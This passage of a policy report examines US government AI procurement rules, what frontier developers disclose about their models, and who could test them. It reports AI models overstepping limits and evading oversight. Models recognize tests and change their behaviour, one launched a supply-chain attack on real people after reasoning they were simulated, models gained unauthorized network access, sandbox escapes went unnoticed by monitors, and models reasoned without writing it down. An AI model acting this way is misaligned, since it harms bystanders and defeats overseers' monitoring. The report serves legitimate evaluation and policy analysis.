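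Contractors worried that the draft would make them disclose trade secrets. It set a 30-day deadline after award only for naming the AI systems in use and reporting whether anyone had adapted them to certain outside rules, such as foreign ones. Other documents were due only on request, and the government had to keep them confidential unless a law required disclosure. The law firm Baker Botts therefore overstated the draft when it argued that contractors would have to disclose training methods and system limitations within 30 days. Still, GSA responded to the concern. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties. The exemption could let developers withhold safety evidence from agencies, since a developer might regard a detailed record of successful attacks on its model as a trade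 secret.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that most of its members that sell AI build their products on other companies' models. These members can document their own prompts and settings, but they do not have the developer's internal test methods. The group asked GSA to limit the duty to information that a contractor holds or controls, and to accept whatever documents the developer makes available commercially.

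Under the final clause, contractors must still provide some documents on request, including the methods they use to test for violations of the unbiased AI principles. GSA deleted its own list of those principles (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*), so contractors have to consult the executive order to find out what to test for.

For agents, the final clause also requires a record of what the system did. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post on contract terms, describes this record as a summary of the agent's recorded intermediate steps, the models it used, the sources it retrieved and any access by human reviewers. Agencies must be able to get the record through a documented software interface. If the capability does not exist when the contract begins, the contractor must make best efforts to develop it and provide an alternative in the meantime.

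An agency could use such a record to investigate an agent that had, say, deleted files without permission. GSA warns in the clause that the summary does not faithfully explain the model's internal reasoning. The contractor only has to include the steps that the system records, so the record may omit the step that matters most to an investigation.

### The government's own tests

The government's right to test the model itself is the most useful safety term in the clause. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to run automated tests at any time, using its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chose. The contractor had to provide tools and interfaces for running them.

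Testing the deployed system matters because a contractor may add its own filters and instructions to a developer's model, or turn some off, so the developer's published results might come from a different configuration. The draft also made the benchmarks government property and let agencies keep them secret, which would make it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass them.

GSA kept the testing right in the final clause, though contractors now need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools. The right has other limits too:

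- The tests are automated. An expert who spends a month looking for ways around a filter is doing something else, and the clause does not clearly give that person access.
- An agency may test but does not have to, and many agencies lack the staff or the benchmarks to do it well.
- There is no score that the model must reach.
- The right comes from the contract, so an agency cannot use it to compare bidders before award.

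An agency that dislikes the results can suspend use of the model. In the March and June drafts, this right lasted until the contractor had satisfactorily addressed the performance problems. Under the final clause, the government can suspend use "at any time", so it need not prove that a problem exists. This strengthens the agency's position after a bad test, at least on paper, but an agency that depends on the model for its daily work might find suspension too disruptive.

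Critics objected mostly to another part of the same paragraph, which lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know exactly what this meant and that officials might use it to reject a vendor over views they disliked. The March draft's list does not define "safety" either, so an agency can test for whatever harm concerns it, but vendors have little idea what to prepare for.

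### When the model changes

The NSA left most of the checking of new versions to the vendor's analysts, while GSA's clause gives agencies time to do it themselves. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. The agency gets at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

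Zava cautions that this is not a guarantee, because the contractor only has to make reasonable efforts. If another company controls the retirement date, the contractor must pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Developers sometimes give more notice than GSA asks for. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and named a replacement.

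Thirty days is enough for an agency to rerun its existing automated tests, but not to design new ones, and probably not to find an outside evaluator and complete a careful study. The March draft also did not define major and minor versions. Developers choose their own version numbers, so they could release a large change in behaviour as a minor version and leave the agency with only 15 days. If the agency decides that the new model is unsafe, it can stop using it, but these terms do not require the contractor to keep the old one running.

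The other protection requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, increases bias, or makes outputs less accurate or truthful. The contractor must describe the change, the reason for it, how it evaluated the change and any harm it found. This term comes closer than any other in the clause to making a vendor deliver unfavourable safety evidence without being asked.

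The contractor has seven days to report a change, counted from when it identifies the change rather than when the change happens. A weaker model could be in use for months, and the contractor would still be on time if it reported the change within a week of noticing. The notice term also does not require the contractor to look for changes. A company that reran its safety tests after every update would have more to report than one that never tested, so the term by itself gives vendors a small reason to test less.

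The June draft also required 30 days' notice before a contractor added or replaced an LLM, reduced its data protections, or altered the model to comply with foreign law. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that its members often learn of changes to another company's model only from the release notes. It wanted to limit both this notice and the seven-day notice to changes a contractor knows about or could reasonably discover. The limit would have little effect on the seven-day notice, since a contractor cannot identify a change it does not know about.

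### Refusals and the licence

The March draft would have licensed the government to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". GSA added that this would not require anyone to retrain a model or change its weights.

That exception would have treated two kinds of safeguard differently. A vendor could have kept the refusals that developers train into the model itself. Developers also run separate filters that block certain questions or answers, and a vendor can switch these off without changing the weights. Baker Botts read the term as aimed at such filters. A government laboratory may have good reasons to ask about nerve agents, and an official may not want a company to decide which lawful work the government can do, which was also an issue in the Pentagon's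 dispute with Anthropic. But a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents also protects the agency against a dishonest employee or an outsider with a stolen password.

The draft would also have required contractors to report changes that weakened guardrails, even though the licence could have required them to remove some guardrails from the start. In that case, an agency that wanted evidence about a vendor's filters would have been buying a product with some of those filters turned off, and the developer's published test results might no longer have applied to it.

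GSA backed away from this language in June and narrowed the licence. The Professional Services Council, which represents federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence and other changes that preserved contractors' ownership of their intellectual property (PSC 2026).

### Vendors that did not build the model

Many agencies buy AI from a reseller or an integrator (a company that builds a service around someone else's model), so someone has to get the developer to cooperate. In March GSA made the contractor responsible for the conduct of every company that provided the AI system. In June it gave contractors two ways to show that they had been careful. They could write the clause's requirements into their agreements with the developer and other suppliers, known as flow-down, or get a signed statement from each supplier that it had met them. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules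 for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) points out that flow-down would have reached companies that had no contract with the government.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement thought neither method would work. It explained that the large developers sell on standard terms that they do not negotiate and do not sign statements for individual customers. Its members would be liable for failures they could not prevent. The group offered GSA two alternatives:

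1. Contractors could rely on documents that developers already have, such as security certifications and FedRAMP authorization packages.
2. GSA could negotiate terms with the frontier developers itself and publish a list of accepted companies for contractors to choose from.

The first would be easy for developers, but those documents mostly concern data and computer security. An agency would learn little from them about whether a user could talk the model into something dangerous. The second resembles the Evaluated Products List, except that the NSA listed a product after examining it, while GSA would list a company after agreeing contract terms with it. GSA could make test results one of those terms, and it would have more bargaining power with a developer than a small reseller has.

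Developers of open models had a separate complaint. They publish models for anyone to download and may never learn that a federal contractor is using one, so it is hard to get them to sign anything. PSC called the flow-down duties unworkable for them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had major concerns, including that the rule might exclude open-source AI. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

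GSA changed the final clause in response. The requirements now pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia asked for. Contractors must use best efforts to vet those subcontractors, and can show compliance with signed statements and records of their own checks. They must report material violations of the clause within 72 hours, whereas the June draft required them to report "any known non-adherence".

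GSA also defined different kinds of open model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A "fully open model" is one whose design, weights, code and training data are all public. Contractors do not have to pass down the rules on foreign origin and control for these models or for open-source components. This exception does not cover an "open-weight model", whose developer publishes the weights but not the training code and data. The distinction favours models that outsiders can inspect more thoroughly, although GSA applied it to foreign control, not safety.

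Tying the duties to data makes sense for protecting data but works less well for obtaining safety evidence. If an integrator runs a developer's model on its own servers and the developer never sees a government prompt, the developer appears to fall outside the clause's definition of a subcontractor. Yet the developer trained and tested the model and knows how testers got past its safeguards. The agency would have to rely on what the developer had published or what the integrator could persuade it to share.

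### Bias terms and penalties

GSA made the bias terms stricter before it relaxed them. In March contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to follow the unbiased AI principles. The June draft required them to ensure that the model followed those principles, including one that it "must be truthful". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that no existing LLM could guarantee truthfulness, since all of them sometimes make things up. It also called "neutral, nonpartisan" too subjective to test and asked GSA to refer to an established evaluation method.

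The final clause requires only reasonable efforts to make the model acknowledge uncertainty and prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA also dropped the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the changes but noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can go. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, told Will that the new wording still leaves officials some room to pressure a vendor, though less than before.

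GSA also limited how much a contractor could owe if its contract ended for breaking the bias principles. Under the March draft, the contractor would have owed all reasonable decommissioning costs. In June GSA added a cap but left the percentage blank for each contracting officer to fill in. Contractors complained that they could not price a risk of unknown size, and asked for a fixed period, such as 30 or 60 days, to correct problems. The final clause caps the liability at 25 percent of the affected order's value, so a contractor with a $2 million order could owe at most $500,000.

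In both drafts, GSA applied this penalty only to failures on bias. A contractor could have had to pay for the removal of a model that slanted its answers, but the term imposed no penalty if a model's safeguards failed. An agency could still have ended the contract over a safeguard failure and used its ordinary legal remedies, but GSA had not specified a consequence in advance.

### Incidents and government data

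Much of the clause concerns data. The government owns what its users type into the model and what the model produces for them. The March draft barred vendors from using this material to train models for other customers, limited their staff's ability to read it and required them to keep it apart from other customers' data. At the end of the contract, the vendor must delete the government's data, along with any model it has customized for the government, and document the deletion.

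GSA's drafts also required contractors to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it, give daily updates until they had resolved it and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days. But GSA took its definition of an incident from a federal law on information security, and the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that this left no definition specific to AI. A contractor would clearly have to report an attacker stealing prompts from a server. It might reasonably wonder whether the definition also covered a model giving an authorized user working instructions for a weapon, since that would involve no break-in and no lost data.

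The group wanted a separate category for AI incidents partly so that its members wouldn't have to file duplicate reports. Such a category would also help agencies that want safety evidence, because records of real failures include problems that pre-sale tests can miss.

### Defense purchases

A separate presidential memorandum, issued in June 2026, covers AI in national security. Congress has also added rules for the Defense Department. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act requires an AI security framework, but the framework may take longer to affect contracts because Congress wanted it written into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, and the department has suspended that program's second phase.

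The team that section 1533 created has until June 2027 to produce its standard for assessing models, so vendors do not yet have one to meet. The department could then use the standard to choose between bidders, or only to check models it has already bought.

The act's clearest condition on purchases concerns who made the model. Section 1532 requires the department to remove AI made by the Chinese developer DeepSeek from its systems and restricts contractors from using it on defense work. GSA's March draft similarly allowed only American AI systems, but the agency later moved to a risk-based review of foreign ownership. A rule about origin is much easier to write into a contract than a rule about behaviour because officials can apply it without testing anything, but it gives them no information about how an American model behaves.

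### Data, bias and safety

Sorted by what they protect, the main terms for civilian purchases are these:

- **Data:** government ownership of prompts and outputs, the ban on training commercial models with nonpublic data, limits on who can see the data, reports of security incidents, and deletion at the end of the contract.
- **Bias:** the unbiased AI principles in the executive order, reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity, documents on how the contractor tests for bias, and government tests for ideological content.
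- **Safety:** notice of weakened guardrails, access to successor models, records of what agents did, government benchmarks where the agency chooses to test for harm, the right to suspend use, and testing before high-impact use.

System cards belong under both bias and safety, because OMB requests them to address bias and developers often use them to report on safety.

None of these terms makes winning a contract depend on safety evidence. To get an order under GSA's clause, a company must promise to hand over documents, report certain changes and cooperate with tests, but it can promise all this without having tested its model for any serious harm. The company provides the documents on request and sends the notices after something has gone wrong, and the government starts its tests once the contract is running.

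M-26-04 comes closest to requiring safety evidence, because agencies must ask for a card when they buy a model. An official could treat a bidder without one as ineligible. But OMB didn't set any safety result that the card must show, so two bidders could both satisfy the request with very different test results. For that difference to affect the award, the agency would have to write its own requirement or scoring factor into the solicitation.

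## What can a frontier developer show a buyer, and where does the comparison break?

A frontier developer can show a buyer how it wants its model to behave, how the model performed on many tests, and why the company thinks the remaining risk is low. It usually withholds most details of training. The developer itself does not know how the model arrives at an answer, and it cannot rule out harmful behaviour that its tests missed. Vendors in the 1990s also withheld documents, but their engineers could say which part of a system enforced a rule.

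### The documents side by side

Anthropic's publications from the second half of 2026 can stand in for the thirteen security documents that an agency could order with an A1 system. In August the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses whether its models could cause a catastrophe. In November it released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card's sections in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. They include a summary of training, evaluations of biological and cyber threats, an outside report on the model's capabilities, an update on alignment risk, and tests of prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material an agent reads).

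The table sets each trusted-system document beside its nearest AI counterpart. "Delivered" means that the developer publishes it or gives it to ordinary customers.

| Trusted-system document | Nearest AI counterpart | Delivered | Withheld | Unknown even to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security policy model | Published behaviour specification, such as Claude's constitution | The text | – | Whether the model follows it in situations nobody tested |
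| Philosophy of Protection Report | Risk report | The main argument and its stated limitations | Some examples, and details of weak points in monitoring | Whether the argument overlooks a serious risk |
| Design Specification | Training summary in the system card | A short description | Weights, computing power and most training details | How the trained model produces a particular answer |
| Top-level specifications and Verification Report | None | – | – | Everything the documents would contain |
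| Test plan, procedures and reports | Capability, misuse and alignment evaluations | Scores and descriptions of methods | Many test materials and successful attacks | How the model acts when it does not suspect a test |
| Covert Channel Analysis Report | Tests of whether monitors catch a misbehaving agent | Some results | Details that would help somebody evade the monitor | Ways around the monitor that nobody has tried |
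| Configuration Management Plan | Version names, release notes and control of the weights | Names, notes and retirement dates | Internal records of changes | Which behaviours a round of training altered |
| Trusted Facility Manual and user's guide | Deployment guidance and usage policy | Published documentation | – | Which settings are safe inside a particular agency's systems |

The match in the first row is weaker than it looks. A B2 policy model came with a mathematical proof, whereas Claude's constitution states in ordinary prose how Anthropic wants the model to act. For example, it encourages Claude to behave the same way whether or not Claude thinks it is being tested. An agency can read the constitution and decide whether it wants a model with those aims, but the text does not show that training achieved them. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey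 of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The risk report comes closer to what the Orange Book's authors wanted, because it sets out an argument that a reader can check step by step. Its part on misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) makes eight main claims. According to one of them, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that the company has not noticed, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence:

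- its experience with earlier models
- its experience with training processes that it designed to be adversarial
- the particular methods it used to train the current models
- the results of its alignment tests

Individually, two of these make hidden misalignment "unlikely" and two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Together they make it "very unlikely" if they are fairly independent, but they might not be. If models have learned to behave well whenever they suspect a test, both the current tests and the company's good experience with earlier models would be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem, listing as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

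### Documents that the law already requires

Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require developers to write some of this documentation whether or not an agency asks for it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rule | Main documents | Who receives them |
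|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework; a report with each new frontier model that summarizes assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played; reports of serious incidents; summaries of risk from the developer's internal use | The public gets the first two, and a state emergency office gets the rest |
| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar documents, since New York amended the act to follow California's law closely; incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a new state office |
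| EU code of practice | A safety framework; a model report with test results and the reasons for accepting the risk; technical documentation | Mainly the EU's AI Office, with some documentation for companies that build on the model |

The EU report covers the most rows of the comparison table. In it, a developer that signs the code's safety chapter describes the model's architecture and training, specifies how it intends the model to behave, and includes the system prompt. The developer must also update the report when something important changes. A US agency has no right to see the report a company sends to Brussels, but it could ask for a copy in its own contract. The developer would already have written the report, much as the vendor of an evaluated product in the 1990s had already written its design documents.

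California law lets companies cut trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. They must describe what kind of material they cut and why, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An agency that relies on a published report therefore has somewhat more protection than one that relies on a sales brochure.

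None of these rules sets a score that a model must reach. The two state laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a very capable model that took less computing to train could fall outside them.

Companies can also write the legally required document separately from the one they use to govern themselves. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes Anthropic for adding a weaker "frontier compliance framework" to its existing safety policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an agency that asked only for the legally required framework would get the weaker promises.

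### Facts that a developer withholds

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) explains that the company withholds some safety information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Vendors of trusted systems had the same commercial worry about their source code, but they showed it to the NSA's evaluators in confidence. The executive order on AI purchases allows a similar approach, since it does not stop a developer from showing sensitive material to an evaluator.

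The industry has become less open by at least one measure. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025, probably in part because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened once people were using their models. A high score shows only that a company published information, which could itself be alarming.

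METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the misalignment part of Anthropic's August risk report with confidential access to the company's internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight" because the reviewers worked only from that document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

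The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic had correctly rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. METR's reviewers read them and thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This weakened one of the reasons for METR's main conclusion but did not overturn it. An agency with only the public report could have reached the same conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much.

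METR had much more access for its next review, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

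METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that this time Anthropic used its right to make cuts, redacting most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and indicate where a cut mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

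The speed of a company's research is not a property of the product an agency buys. But an agency that accepted an outside evaluator's conclusion about a model's safety could be relying on evidence it had never seen. Buyers who used the Evaluated Products List hadn't seen the evidence either, but a government agency controlled access to it. In METR's case, the company that made the product decided what everybody else could read.

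Other developers have also given outsiders confidential access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they used internally, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, METR found that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Agencies can therefore handle most withheld facts much as they did in the 1980s, by sending in someone they trust and negotiating what that person may report.

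### Facts that a developer does not know

An evaluator of a trusted system could concentrate on the small part that checked each request for data. The rest of the software mattered much less because it had to go through that part to reach a file. If a user without clearance opened a secret document, engineers could look for the faulty check and correct it.

A language model has no equivalent part. It uses the same billions of weights to draft a memo and to refuse a request, and no programmer wrote a rule that it has to consult before it answers. Even if a developer handed over every training document and every weight, the agency's experts could not determine from them what the model would do if someone split a request for help with a weapon into small questions asked over several days.

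Developers put ordinary controls around a model, such as a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach. An agency could ask for documents about the sandbox that look much like those of the 1990s. These would help it judge what the agent can reach, but not whether the agent will use its permitted access properly, for example when it has permission to delete records.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, might eventually fill in some of the "unknown" column. Lindsey reported in December 2026 that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that his team was shifting its focus to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had been more successful at translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic was already using such tools in some of its monitors. But the team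 did not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

An agency could therefore ask for these readings as supporting evidence, though not as a replacement for an A1 verification report, which had to account for all the source code. The readings could show, for example, that a model was internally treating a situation as a test when its written output didn't mention it.

**Models that suspect a test.** Without a design to inspect, an agency has to rely more on tests, and models increasingly recognize them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. In 96 percent of runs in one of its tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

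The 96 percent figure counts runs in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, but does not show that the model was sure or that it would have acted differently if it had not suspected a test. Anthropic used a narrower measure in its system card. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

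The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about what those choices were. An agency that received the card would know that suspecting a test often changed the model's behavior, but not whether the model behaved better or worse. It therefore couldn't tell whether the scores were too flattering or too harsh.

Suspecting that it is being tested can make a model behave worse. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said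 the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

This is a problem for anyone hoping to get safety evidence by asking the model. Engineers could catch errors in a trusted system's manual by checking it against the code, but a model's answers about what it would do are just more output from the system under test. Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated. An agency could apply the same rule when a vendor tries to explain away a poor result.

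Developers can also be unaware of what their models have already done. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an evaluation partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

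The fourth incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model in March with access to nonpublic evidence, but neither organization knew about the incident yet. Confidential access could not have revealed it, because Anthropic had only an unread log to share. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude's review of those found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is somewhat reassuring, although Anthropic was relying on its own model to review the transcripts.

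An audit log on a trusted system had a similar weakness, since somebody had to read it. But its entries recorded definite events, such as a user opening a file. The scan of AI transcripts had to pick out conduct that was unacceptable only in context, because breaking into a system was the models' assigned task in the cybersecurity tests.

Many companies now use one AI model to monitor another. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. The researchers' tests at AISI indicate that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

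In one experiment, researchers had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. They tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the least protected sandbox, it escaped without triggering an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of all runs in which the model refused to try. When those are included, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of runs. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

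Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model writes it down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Agents that can reason this much without writing it down could leave less of their reasoning in the activity records that federal contracts now require. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that takes a lot of reasoning or is hard to hide.

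The field also lacks agreed ways to measure these risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk about auditing and verifying AI companies, because the companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. They report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. She wants the evidence itself to be public so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be. The Orange Book faced the same problem, but it drew on a decade of government-funded research and had the narrower goal of keeping people from reading files they were not cleared to see.

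### Facts that expire

Some evidence goes out of date soon after the developer produces it. Anthropic's August report assessed the company's models as of 15 July. By 9 November the company was selling Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2, so an agency had to read the August report together with the update in the new system card.

Test results can change a lot between versions of a model. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported on tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox to see whether models would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. An agency that had ruled out the older model would have had good reason to consider the newer one. But the newer model also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour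 in real use harder to predict. The agency could not conclude from the lower rate alone that the newer model was twelve times safer.

The reasons for a favourable assessment can also stop applying. METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. A more capable successor would weaken that reason even if its alignment and safeguards were just as good. The Orange Book's evaluators did not face this problem, because a faster version of an operating system was no better at getting around its own access controls.

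**Safeguards.** Evidence can stop applying when safeguards differ, even if the weights stay the same. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organizations can get Mythos. A test of how much Mythos helps with a cyberattack is therefore weak evidence of what a Fable customer could obtain. Testers often switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do at worst, as AISI did in its sandbox experiment and Anthropic's partner did in its cybersecurity tests. Those results are useful, but they apply to a configuration that most agencies will never run.

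An agency or integrator can quickly change a model's system prompt (its standing instructions) without telling the developer. Small changes to what a model is told about its situation can affect its behaviour. OpenAI found that agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An agency that added a similar warning to its system prompt, perhaps to encourage good behaviour, could have a poorer record of the model's reasoning to investigate than the one the developer tested.

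Version control solves only part of this. A developer can store each set of weights, compute a digital fingerprint of it and later use the fingerprint to prove that an agency is using the version the developer tested. But an agency that reaches the model over the internet has to take the developer's word for this or get an outside party to check. If the fingerprints differ, the developer knows that something changed but not whether the change matters, so it still has to rerun its tests.

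Each test result is most useful when labeled with the model version, system prompt, active safeguards and date. Without this information, an agency could have a thorough and honest test report about a product it is not using.

### The Orange Book did not prove systems secure either

A developer might reply that the old evidence was weaker than this comparison suggests. Even an A1 rating did not cover the whole machine, and according to Lipner, products evaluated under the later Common Criteria withstood attacks no better than other products.

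This reply is right that an agency that refused to buy any AI model without a proof of safety would be demanding something no vendor of a trusted system ever supplied. It is also right that incomplete evidence can be useful. METR could not rule out misalignment based on Anthropic's report, but it could still identify weak arguments in it.

But the comparison did not depend on proof. When testers broke into a B2 system, the developer could find the flaw, correct it, and check that the correction had not caused another. A developer that learns of a successful attack on its model can train the model to resist it or add a filter. But it can check what else the training changed only by sampling the model's behaviour, so it cannot identify every change. A trusted system's access check also worked the same way during an evaluation as at any other time, whereas a model may behave differently when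 it detects a test. These differences make each AI test result a weaker guide to untested situations, and more documents from the vendor would not remove them.

Members of the Common Criteria eventually gave up most detailed design examinations as unhelpful. Design explanations are the evidence AI developers are least able to provide, so the empty cells in the table may matter less to an agency than they first appear to. A record of what happened when skilled people spent weeks attacking the product would be more useful, and a developer can produce one for a model. The record would still list only the failures those people found in the version they attacked.

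An official would then have to decide whether to use the model anyway. Like the officials who accredited trusted systems, this official could approve it only for limited uses. Such limits are more important for AI because they can reduce the harm from a failure that neither the developer nor the agency foresaw. If a model had good test results but nobody could explain them, the official could reasonably let it summarize public documents but deny it access to payroll systems.

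## Who could test the models for government buyers?

In late 2026 nobody tests AI models for federal buyers the way the NSA tested trusted systems, with one published result that every agency could reuse. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) comes closest. It has examined unreleased models with their safeguards removed, but it has published little about the American models that agencies actually buy. Several other bodies could do part of the job:

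| Possible tester | Basis for testing | Access to models | What a buyer could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements with developers | Often before release, with safeguards reduced or removed | Published reports, mostly on Chinese models |
| NSA | Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before outside partners get the model | Probably little, because the benchmarks are classified |
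| GSA | Its contract clause and its own AI platform | The product as federal users see it | Results of tests that GSA or the agency runs |
| Defense Department | Its own contracts, and a team that Congress created | Depends on the contract | An assessment standard due by June 2027 |
| National laboratories | Work for the Energy Department and agreements with developers | Depends on the agreement | Advice to officials with clearances |
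| Private evaluators | Agreements with developers | From the public interface up to confidential internal evidence | Whatever the developer lets them publish or share |

An agency may consider results from any of these sources when it chooses a winner, as long as the solicitation covers them. It is harder to get results that exist for every bidder and that the agency is free to use.

### CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI in 2025 by reorganizing the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress has not written its duties into law, and no developer has to cooperate with it.

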